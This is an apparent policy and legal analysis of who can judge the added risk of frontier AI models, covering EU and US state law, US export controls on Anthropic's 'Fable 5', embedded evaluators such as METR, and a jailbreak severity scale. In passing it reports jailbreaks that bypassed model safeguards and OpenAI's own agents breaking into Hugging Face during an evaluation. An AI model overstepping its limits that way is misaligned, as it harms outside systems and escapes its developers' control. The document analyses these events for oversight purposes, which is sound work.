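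Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer for new safeguards against a risk only if its evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but sets no separate evidence requirement for this more drastic step. Any measure must be "necessary and appropriate". A developer could use marginal risk to argue that withdrawing its model is unnecessary if an equally dangerous one stays on sale. The Commission could respond by acting against both, since it says the rules cover providers that place models on the EU market wherever they are based.

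The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requests a measure. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Anthropic's talks with the US government in June ended in a somewhat similar bargain, but no statute set out how to reach one or what legal force it would have.

Article 90 applied from August 2, 2026 under the Act's original timetable, according to *Article 90* on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The powers to evaluate models and request measures are in the same part of the law and had the same starting date. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, changed other parts of the Act, but the Commission's consolidated text marks no changes in Articles 52, 92 or 93. According to DLA Piper, a provider that put its model on the market before August 2, 2025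 does not have to comply until two years after that date. An older model's release date could therefore decide a dispute before anyone considered the evidence of risk.

Developers also have procedural rights. The recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* refers to Article 18 of an earlier EU regulation on product safety. Article 18 requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts. In an emergency, the authority can act first but must then hear the company as soon as possible.

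A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, usually within two months. The decision stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. On complex technical questions, EU judges have traditionally looked for manifest errors, faulty procedure and inadequate reasons, and left the scientific assessment to the Commission. A developer would therefore have a stronger case if it could show that the Commission had ignored its comparison with other models than if it disagreed with the weight the Commission gave that comparison. The court has full power to replace the Commission's judgement on fines with its own.

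### California's exception for public information

SB 53 builds a baseline into its definition of catastrophic risk. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed activity, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

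The definition excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data, so the term covers open-weight models and the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The exclusion applies if a model repeats a passage from a public textbook, but not if the only other source of the passage is a rival's chatbot, because the chatbot runs on a foundation model. For information, SB 53 therefore uses a kind of pre-AI baseline, and a developer can't rely on the exclusion just because other companies' models give the same dangerous advice.

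The words "substantially similar form" limit the exception further. Suppose the steps for making a toxin are spread over 40 scientific papers, and a model assembles them into one set of instructions and corrects the mistakes. Each fact was public, but the instructions arguably were not public in a substantially similar form. Such assembly may be most of what a beginner gains from a model.

The definition doesn't settle how to treat a chatbot's answer that someone posts on a public website. The website is arguably a source other than a foundation model. If so, one developer's leak could turn dangerous advice into public information for all the others. A court might instead decide that the chatbot was still the real source.

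The exception also applies only to information. It wouldn't help a developer whose model carried out a cyberattack by itself, even if older software could have done the same. Under SB 53, a developer could still use a comparison with rival models to argue that its own model didn't "materially contribute" to a disaster, because the attacker had equally good help from another model. The statute doesn't specify how much contribution is material when any one of several models would have been enough.

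SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release. Only California's attorney general can sue over a violation, such as a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework, for up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general would ordinarily have to prove the violation, and the developer could present its evidence to the court. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A public claim that a model adds no risk could fall under this rule, so a company has a reason to keep the test results that support the claim.

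New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover similar developers to California's SB 53. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. In the EU, a developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. The states make the threshold part of the definition, so a model above it is still covered even if the developer has evidence that it is harmless. Sharing California's threshold doesn't mean that the other two states share its exception. Whether a rival model counts in the comparison there depends on how each statute defines the harm.

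### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 told federal agencies to set up a classified process within 60 days for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model would become a "covered frontier model". It also told them to set up a voluntary arrangement for developers of such models by the same deadline. According to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, the director of the NSA designates these models after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

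The order doesn't define a covered frontier model, and Latham & Watkins warned that the exact threshold might never become public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the baseline is fixed or rises as other models improve. Cooley reads the instruction that agencies should "maintain" the process as a sign that it will follow the state of the art. If so, a model could lose its designation once its abilities became common. If the threshold is fixed, the model would stay covered, and ordinary models would eventually be covered too.

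A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. A developer that takes part can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Under the order, this access comes before even a limited release, so the public might wait considerably longer than 30 days. The published summaries describe no way to appeal a designation, though in principle a developer doesn't need one because it can decline to take part.

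The order gives little support to the officials' complaint that Anthropic released Fable 5 before a clearinghouse could approve it. The clearinghouse it creates is for finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and the Treasury had until July 2 to form it. The arrangement for reviewing models was due by August 1. Anthropic released the model on June 9, before either deadline.

The Commerce Department's use of export controls cast doubt on how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) called this the real question facing the industry. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* went further, describing the directive as the compulsory approval system that the order had disclaimed. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave these critics some support in July. When a congressman asked how the government could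 get the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow the order's path, according to S&P Global. He also said he expected the government to write more rules on releases. For now, a developer that declines a voluntary review has to consider the chance of a compulsory order.

### The legal basis of the letter to Anthropic

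BIS usually controls exports through public lists of goods and technologies. It can act more quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials have used such letters fairly regularly for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, normally to restrict dealings with particular customers. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign national in the world.

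Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, the first being a rule on military intelligence. A version published by the Bureau of Industry and Security allows officials to require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in China, Russia or certain other countries, or serve a military-intelligence purpose there. The rule defines military intelligence in detail but doesn't define "unacceptable".

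It also doesn't require officials to consider what the foreign user already has. If a Chinese military-intelligence unit had a domestic model as good as Fable 5, access to Fable 5 would add little to its abilities, but officials could still find an unacceptable risk that the unit would obtain it. The June 26 letter and the final withdrawal of the controls used the same reasoning. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, both referred to "diversion risks", and the withdrawal referred to those "now presented" by the models. The risk of diversion can fall because a company controls access better, even if the model is as far ahead of its rivals as before.

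A company that applies for a licence under this rule faces a presumption of denial, so it has to persuade officials to make an exception. The requirement is also easier to impose than to lift through a licence. Kessler told the House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to approve an "is informed" letter, and that they did not review the one to Anthropic before it was sent.

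The second ground was a 2018 statute on "emerging and foundational technologies". The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* allows the Commerce Secretary to impose interim controls on such a technology, including by informing a single company. But several agencies must first identify the technology together, through a process that includes public notice and comment. They must consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology, whether controls would limit its spread, and how controls would affect development in the United States. Considering these factors comes close to assessing marginal risk. If officials skipped the process, they also skipped the only step at which this statute would have required them to compare the model with foreign alternatives.

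Four members of Congress raised this point in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the required process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to bypass that process. Under the statute, even interim controls apply to technology that the agencies have already identified. A defender of the department's action could argue that interim controls would be pointless if they had to wait for public comments, but would have to reconcile that argument with the statute's wording.

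### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds also depend on whether Fable 5 makes an export when it answers a question from someone abroad or from a foreigner in the United States. The user gets an answer, while the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that industry has relied on for the view that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

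Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument from the export rules on software. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but giving them object code, the form a computer runs, does not, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. The government might argue that access to a model amounts to a transfer because a rival can train its own model on the answers. According to the essay, that argument is hard to reconcile with the object code rule, under which the possibility of laborious copying isn't enough to make sharing the code an export.

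Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal framework "facially plausible". The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might qualify. Even then, a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. The letter targeted the models as a whole and didn't identify any answers or controlled items of this kind.

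Even if access counts as an export, the letter's scope is hard to explain. The rule on military intelligence concerns named countries, but the letter also applied to a Canadian programmer and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Mayer Brown found some public facts to support concern about foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported abilities, but no precedent for requiring licences worldwide on that ground.

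### A comparison test already in the export rules

Export law recognises the argument that a restriction is pointless if buyers can go elsewhere. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* states that one country's controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally less effective. It also limits controls to what is necessary for national security or foreign policy, and requires officials to consider the economic effects first.

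The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 768* sets out a detailed procedure for claims of "foreign availability", meaning that a comparable item is available abroad. A company has to address four criteria: whether the country concerned can actually obtain the item, whether the item comes from outside the United States, whether there is enough of it to make the export control ineffective, and whether it is of comparable quality.

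The second criterion would exclude most of the evidence from Anthropic's replication tests. GPT-5.5 and the older Claude models come from American companies, so the only model in those tests that could count is Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi would probably meet the quantity requirement, because software is easy to copy. The dispute would then be over quality, which the rule defines partly by the purpose of the control. If the purpose was to block the help that Amazon's researchers had obtained, Anthropic's results suggest that Kimi was comparable. If officials wanted to keep the full abilities of the underlying model from foreign users, Kimi would have to match those too. Anthropic and the government would therefore repeat their disagreement about what to compare when applying the legal test.

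A developer probably could not use this procedure against an "is informed" letter. The rules for comparing quality refer to characteristics on the published control list, and Anthropic's models were not on it. The rules also rest on the Export Administration Act, most of which Congress repealed in 2018. Even where the procedure applies, the Secretary has up to four months to decide, while Fable 5 was back online after 19 days. The President can also keep a control in place despite a finding of foreign availability.

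Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a technical threshold for AI models in a temporary category of its control list. Developers would then know which abilities worried the government, and a company that received a letter could check whether officials applied the same threshold to its competitors.

### Reasons, appeals and US courts

News Times reported that Lutnick's letter gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary. In most fields of US regulation, that would be a serious legal weakness. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, lets judges overturn decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Agencies usually defend themselves by showing that they considered the relevant evidence and explained their choice. A developer could argue that an agency acted arbitrarily if it restricted one model and ignored others that did the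 same work.

Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on public comment and judicial review. Apart from limited exceptions elsewhere in the export statute, a developer can't use the Act to make the Bureau of Industry and Security explain an export control decision, or to ask a judge whether the comparison behind it was reasonable.

The developer can appeal inside the Commerce Department. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, anyone directly harmed by an administrative action of the bureau has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who runs it. For a letter dated June 12, the deadline was July 27. The developer must explain in writing why the bureau should change its decision, and can include test results because courtroom rules of evidence don't apply. The Under Secretary can refuse a hearing and must decide within a "reasonable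 time", with no fixed deadline. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it.

The Under Secretary must decide the appeal in writing and give reasons, so a developer may get its first official explanation only when it loses the appeal. An appeal by Anthropic would have gone to Kessler or an official he chose. Kessler publicly defended the letter in July, and his superior, Lutnick, had signed it.

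A developer can still argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them, though courts accept the second kind of claim only in narrow circumstances. Such a case is about legal authority, for example whether access to a model is an export, so evidence that other models are equally capable would matter less. If the government relied on classified information, it may show this to the judge alone, so the developer might not see the evidence it needs to answer.

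Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5, brought such a case on June 23. It asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company relied on its contractual right to use the model. A week after the filing, the government withdrew the controls, leaving no order in force.

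## Who can decide when the two sides disagree?

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 before any court had ruled on them, so nobody outside the dispute decided how much danger the model had added. To settle such a case, a neutral body would need:

- independence from both the developer and the authority
- access to the disputed model and to its rivals
- the technical skill to test them all
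- enough speed for its answer to matter
- the power to bind both sides

These disputes are unusual because a judge of marginal risk has to test at least two companies' models, whereas an inspector can certify a lift without examining other manufacturers' lifts. Public access is enough to check whether a rival model can repeat a simple task, as Anthropic did with the flaws in Amazon's report. But to compare what closed models could do if their safeguards failed, the judge needs versions without safeguards, which only the developers can supply.

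The judge also needs to know how to make the comparison fair. Agents combine a model with other software. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, warns that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A judge who ran one model with polished tools and its rival with basic ones might therefore measure the tools rather than the models.

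Deciding a dispute quickly means using weaker evidence. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 Sol waited 13 days between its preview and its general release, but the 2025 laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks. A judge in either dispute would have had to rely on replication tests and existing results, or impose a temporary arrangement until better evidence was available.

### Government testers

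CAISI had the access and the skill to judge the dispute over Fable 5. It tested that model's safeguards and, within weeks, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was well placed to compare the two models. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. A finding that Fable 5 added no danger would have contradicted the Commerce Secretary, who signed the letter. There is no public evidence that anyone pressed CAISI's staff for a particular result, and the one finding that Anthropic attributed to them favoured the company. Outsiders can't check this, however, because CAISI did not publish any comparison it may have made.

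Protect Democracy, a US advocacy group, has challenged the secrecy of federal testing in court. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported in early September that critics faulted the agencies for revealing so little about how they test the most capable models, and alleged that the administration could be using its testing framework to hide corruption. The secrecy is not evidence of corruption, though it would make corruption easier to hide.

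Officials have good reasons to withhold some material. A published hacking test can end up in later models' training data, and a full description of a bypass helps attackers. Neither reason applies to the names of the models CAISI used for comparison, the number of attempts it gave each, or the standard it applied. With those three facts, outsiders could have judged whether the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

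The UK AISI answers to neither side in an American dispute, but it depends on developers for access to models before release. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

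Only the US government gave a reason. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that officials followed this policy with every new frontier model. Neither company had answered Kelly's questions by publication, so it is unclear whether either would have withheld its models without the request. The UK AISI helped test Fable 5 before its release in June, which fits the official's account only if the American testers had gone first.

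If US officials can decide when the UK AISI sees a model, they can also delay an independent check on their own decisions. In a dispute like the one over Fable 5, the UK AISI might not be able to examine a new model until the US government had acted. After a public release, it could test the version with safeguards, but it would still need the developer's help to study the model without them.

The European Commission can legally require developers to give it access to their models and to comply with its decisions, and a scientific panel can alert it to dangerous models. But when the Commission wants to restrict a model, it is a party to the dispute, so the developer has to go to the EU courts for a neutral decision.

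### METR at Anthropic

Since the autumn of 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

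METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it also decides which material belongs in those categories. It had more control under earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

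Giving evaluators deeper access has not led to a fuller published record. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's written risk report, so they had fewer confidential details to protect.

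METR was at least allowed to say that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't assess how METR interpreted it. This is a serious limitation because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in, had warned about this problem in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one. Cotra also thinks that companies' current safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. A claim that a model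 "adds little risk" would have the same problem if the company did not name a baseline.

The evaluators have disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR cannot make Anthropic act on that view, though it can sometimes persuade the company. After reviewing an Anthropic report from February, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version and issued an updated review covering the anticipated changes.

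*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence and staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives the evaluators. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

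METR's finances are less of a problem. It is funded by donations, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access to their models and free use of them. METR therefore wouldn't lose fees by criticising a company, but it could lose the access its work depends on. Its disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold is some evidence that this risk hasn't silenced it. A finding that could stop a profitable release would be a stronger test.

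Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. A bank can't send its examiners away, because their powers come from law, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic seems to recognise this difference. According to EconoTimes, the company aims to propose by mid-December 2026 how governments could help such evaluators with money, access and independence.

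### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing the company's tests for problems such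 as deception, and that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The assessors control their own conclusions, but OpenAI can affect what they publish and when by requesting delays and the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), don't let OpenAI request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

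Transluce will test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish results about such models. If a government wanted to block a release, Transluce therefore couldn't tell the public what it had found while the model was still internal. It will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own organisation.

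Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessor groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

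### Could these evaluators judge added risk?

Most of this work concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studies of alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research. Neither METR's published plans nor the assessments announced at OpenAI include a test of whether one company's model helps attackers more than a rival's.

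The two subjects also require different kinds of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator judging Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would have needed the filters, the underlying model and comparable access to the models of OpenAI and other companies, and would have had less need for training records or staff messages.

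Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report covered AI agents used inside the companies, but an evaluator could use similar access to compare how well different models find software flaws. SecureBio is another candidate, for disputes about biology. It tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI with the content filters off, and Anthropic now lists it as one of its evaluators.

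Even with this access, an evaluator could not overrule a regulator. If METR had concluded in June that Fable 5 added no danger, the Commerce Department could still have kept the order in place. METR also could not have stopped Anthropic from releasing a model that METR considered dangerous. Its opinion would bind either side only if a law or contract made it binding.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

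Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Once audits begin, a developer covered by the law therefore cannot avoid outside scrutiny by declining to invite an evaluator.

The audits are likely to assess compliance more than added risk. SB 315 resembles California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An auditor can check this by comparing what a developer does with what it promised. That kind of check would have suited the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about which safeguards OpenAI's framework required.

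An auditor could still assess added risk if a framework made the safeguards depend on it. Suppose a developer relaxes its protections because a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. The auditor could ask for the evidence and check whether the developer had followed its own procedure. But without access to the rival's model, the auditor would have difficulty checking the comparison itself. An annual audit would also come too late to settle a dispute that lasts 19 days, although it could discourage careless comparisons.

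### How far judges defer on security

Courts are independent and can bind both a developer and a government. But judges often rely on the government's assessment when it claims a threat to national security, as they did in a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began when the company asked for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain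 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Unlike the Fable 5 dispute, which was about attackers who might misuse a model, this one was about a supplier that might interfere with a product the government relied on. The question of added risk still arises. Other developers can also change or restrict their models, so a comparison would have to establish whether Anthropic was more able or more likely to do so harmfully.

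A federal court in California had reached a contrary result in August, finding that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The two rulings are compatible in principle, because a government can have a plausible security argument under one law and an unlawful motive for acting under another.

The rulings suggest that judges are more willing to examine why the government acted than whether its view of a security risk is correct. Two cases are thin evidence, especially since one of the three appeals judges dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. If the pattern holds, a developer facing another order like the one against Fable 5 would do better with evidence of an improper motive than with proof that rival models can do the same work.

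### When several models could have caused the harm

Judges examine causation more closely when someone who has suffered harm sues for compensation under tort law. They usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. This resembles the question of marginal risk, but it concerns one past event instead of the chance of future ones. A developer could defeat the claim by showing that the attacker would have succeeded without its model.

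The but-for test fails when each of several contributors is replaceable. In the asbestos example from Williams and colleagues, exposure at any two of the five mines would have caused the worker's cancer, so no single mine is a but-for cause.

Some lawyers resolve this by asking whether a defendant's conduct was a necessary part of any combination that was enough to cause the harm. Exposure at any two of the five mines was enough to cause the cancer, but exposure at one alone was not, so each mine is a necessary part of any pair it belongs to. By this test all five mines are causes, and a court can hold each liable.

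Such a rule also gives companies a reason to take precautions that would achieve little alone. Suppose an attacker causes $90 million of damage with help from three companies' models, any one of which would have been enough. Each company could have blocked the attacker from using its model for $5 million. Under a strict but-for test, none pays for the damage, so none has a financial reason to spend the $5 million. If a court instead divides the loss equally among the careless companies, each owes $30 million. A company can avoid its share by taking the precaution, even if the other two don't. If all three take it, they spend $15 million and prevent $90 million of damage.

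The asbestos analogy fits best when an attacker has used several models. Perhaps more often, the attacker will have used one model but could have switched to another. The availability of another model is usually a weak defence in tort law. Someone who breaks a window is liable for it even if a second vandal was waiting to break it. A better defence for the developer would be that a criminal, not the company, chose to do the damage.

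Under nuclear law, operators who fail to take adequate security measures remain liable for harm caused by third parties. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), who describe this rule in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that AI companies should likewise be responsible when others misuse their systems. That is a proposal for AI law, and a court might instead treat a model as an ordinary product that a criminal has misused.

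Following industry practice may not protect a developer either. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court still found the owner careless, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend weak safeguards just by showing that its rivals' were equally weak. The court would also compare the cost of better safeguards with the harm they could have prevented.

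### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Foreseeability matters because tort law generally holds people responsible only for the kinds of harm a reasonable person would have anticipated. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot", but recognising a danger after an attack doesn't prove the company should have foreseen it.

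Causation should be easier to show in this case than in one about misuse. OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack during an internal evaluation, and there is no obvious reason to think another company's agents would have broken into Hugging Face anyway, so it would help OpenAI little to point to equally capable rival models. The harder questions are what OpenAI knew about its agents beforehand and which precautions would have been reasonable.

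A ruling for California could lead other developers to isolate their agents more carefully, but it would come months or years after the break-in. Courts can also do little after a catastrophe that costs more than the responsible company can pay. Kierans and colleagues point to the American nuclear industry, where a 1957 law caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available. The cap ensures quick compensation up to that amount, but it does not limit the damage a reactor can cause.

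### How the candidates compare

| Candidate | Independence | Access to the model and its rivals | Technical skill | Speed | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Weak in a dispute with its own department | Good, by agreement with developers | High | Days or weeks | Only through other officials |
| UK AISI | Strong in a US dispute | Voluntary, and US officials can ask for delays | High | Days or weeks, once it has access | None |
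| METR at Anthropic | No payment, but close ties and revocable access | Deep at Anthropic, by separate agreement elsewhere | High, mainly on loss of control | Weeks | None |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Varies, and OpenAI sets their access | Limited, and only at OpenAI under these agreements | High in their own fields | Six weeks to four months for the pilots with set lengths | None |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Required by law | Probably only the audited developer | Not yet known | Once a year | Probably none over a release |
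| US courts | Strong, but deferential on security | Through evidence from the parties | Dependent on experts | Usually months or years | Strong |

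## Can the two sides agree in advance how to measure added risk?

Even without a neutral body to settle these disputes, developers and officials could agree on how to measure added risk before the next dispute starts. The June talks over Fable 5 had already covered a joint way of judging jailbreaks. According to Awesome Capital's *WH, Anthropic said to draft AI security standards* (2026), it could also help determine when the government might need to intervene.

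At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of such a method, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, after working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. It covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking.

### How the scale works

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. To grade a jailbreak, the scorer works through these steps:

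1. Score the capability gain, which is how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, if misuse would have severe consequences. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
2. Score the breadth, which is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw gets 0.
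3. Score the ease of weaponisation, which is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that works at the first or second try scores high.
4. Score the discoverability, which is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A published technique gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets 0.
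5. Add the four scores and convert the total into a provisional level.
6. Decide whether to raise the level. Nobody may lower it.

Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled the user has to be at handling language models. If a jailbroken model produces many wrong answers and only an expert can pick out the right ones, the capability gain falls, because the attacker still needs hacking expertise.

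*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two examples of Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks as CJS-4. It rates a harmless demonstration of a common database attack, of the kind found in many tutorials, as CJS-0.

The last step exists because the total can understate a danger. A narrow, unreliable jailbreak would score low on breadth and ease, but it could justify an urgent response if it revealed one previously unknown critical flaw in software that millions of companies use. Anthropic also allows a higher level if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known ones. It is unclear whether the scorer can also raise a jailbreak that stopped at zero in the first step. Officials who distrusted a finding of no gain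 would probably want that power, and a developer would probably object to it.

### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

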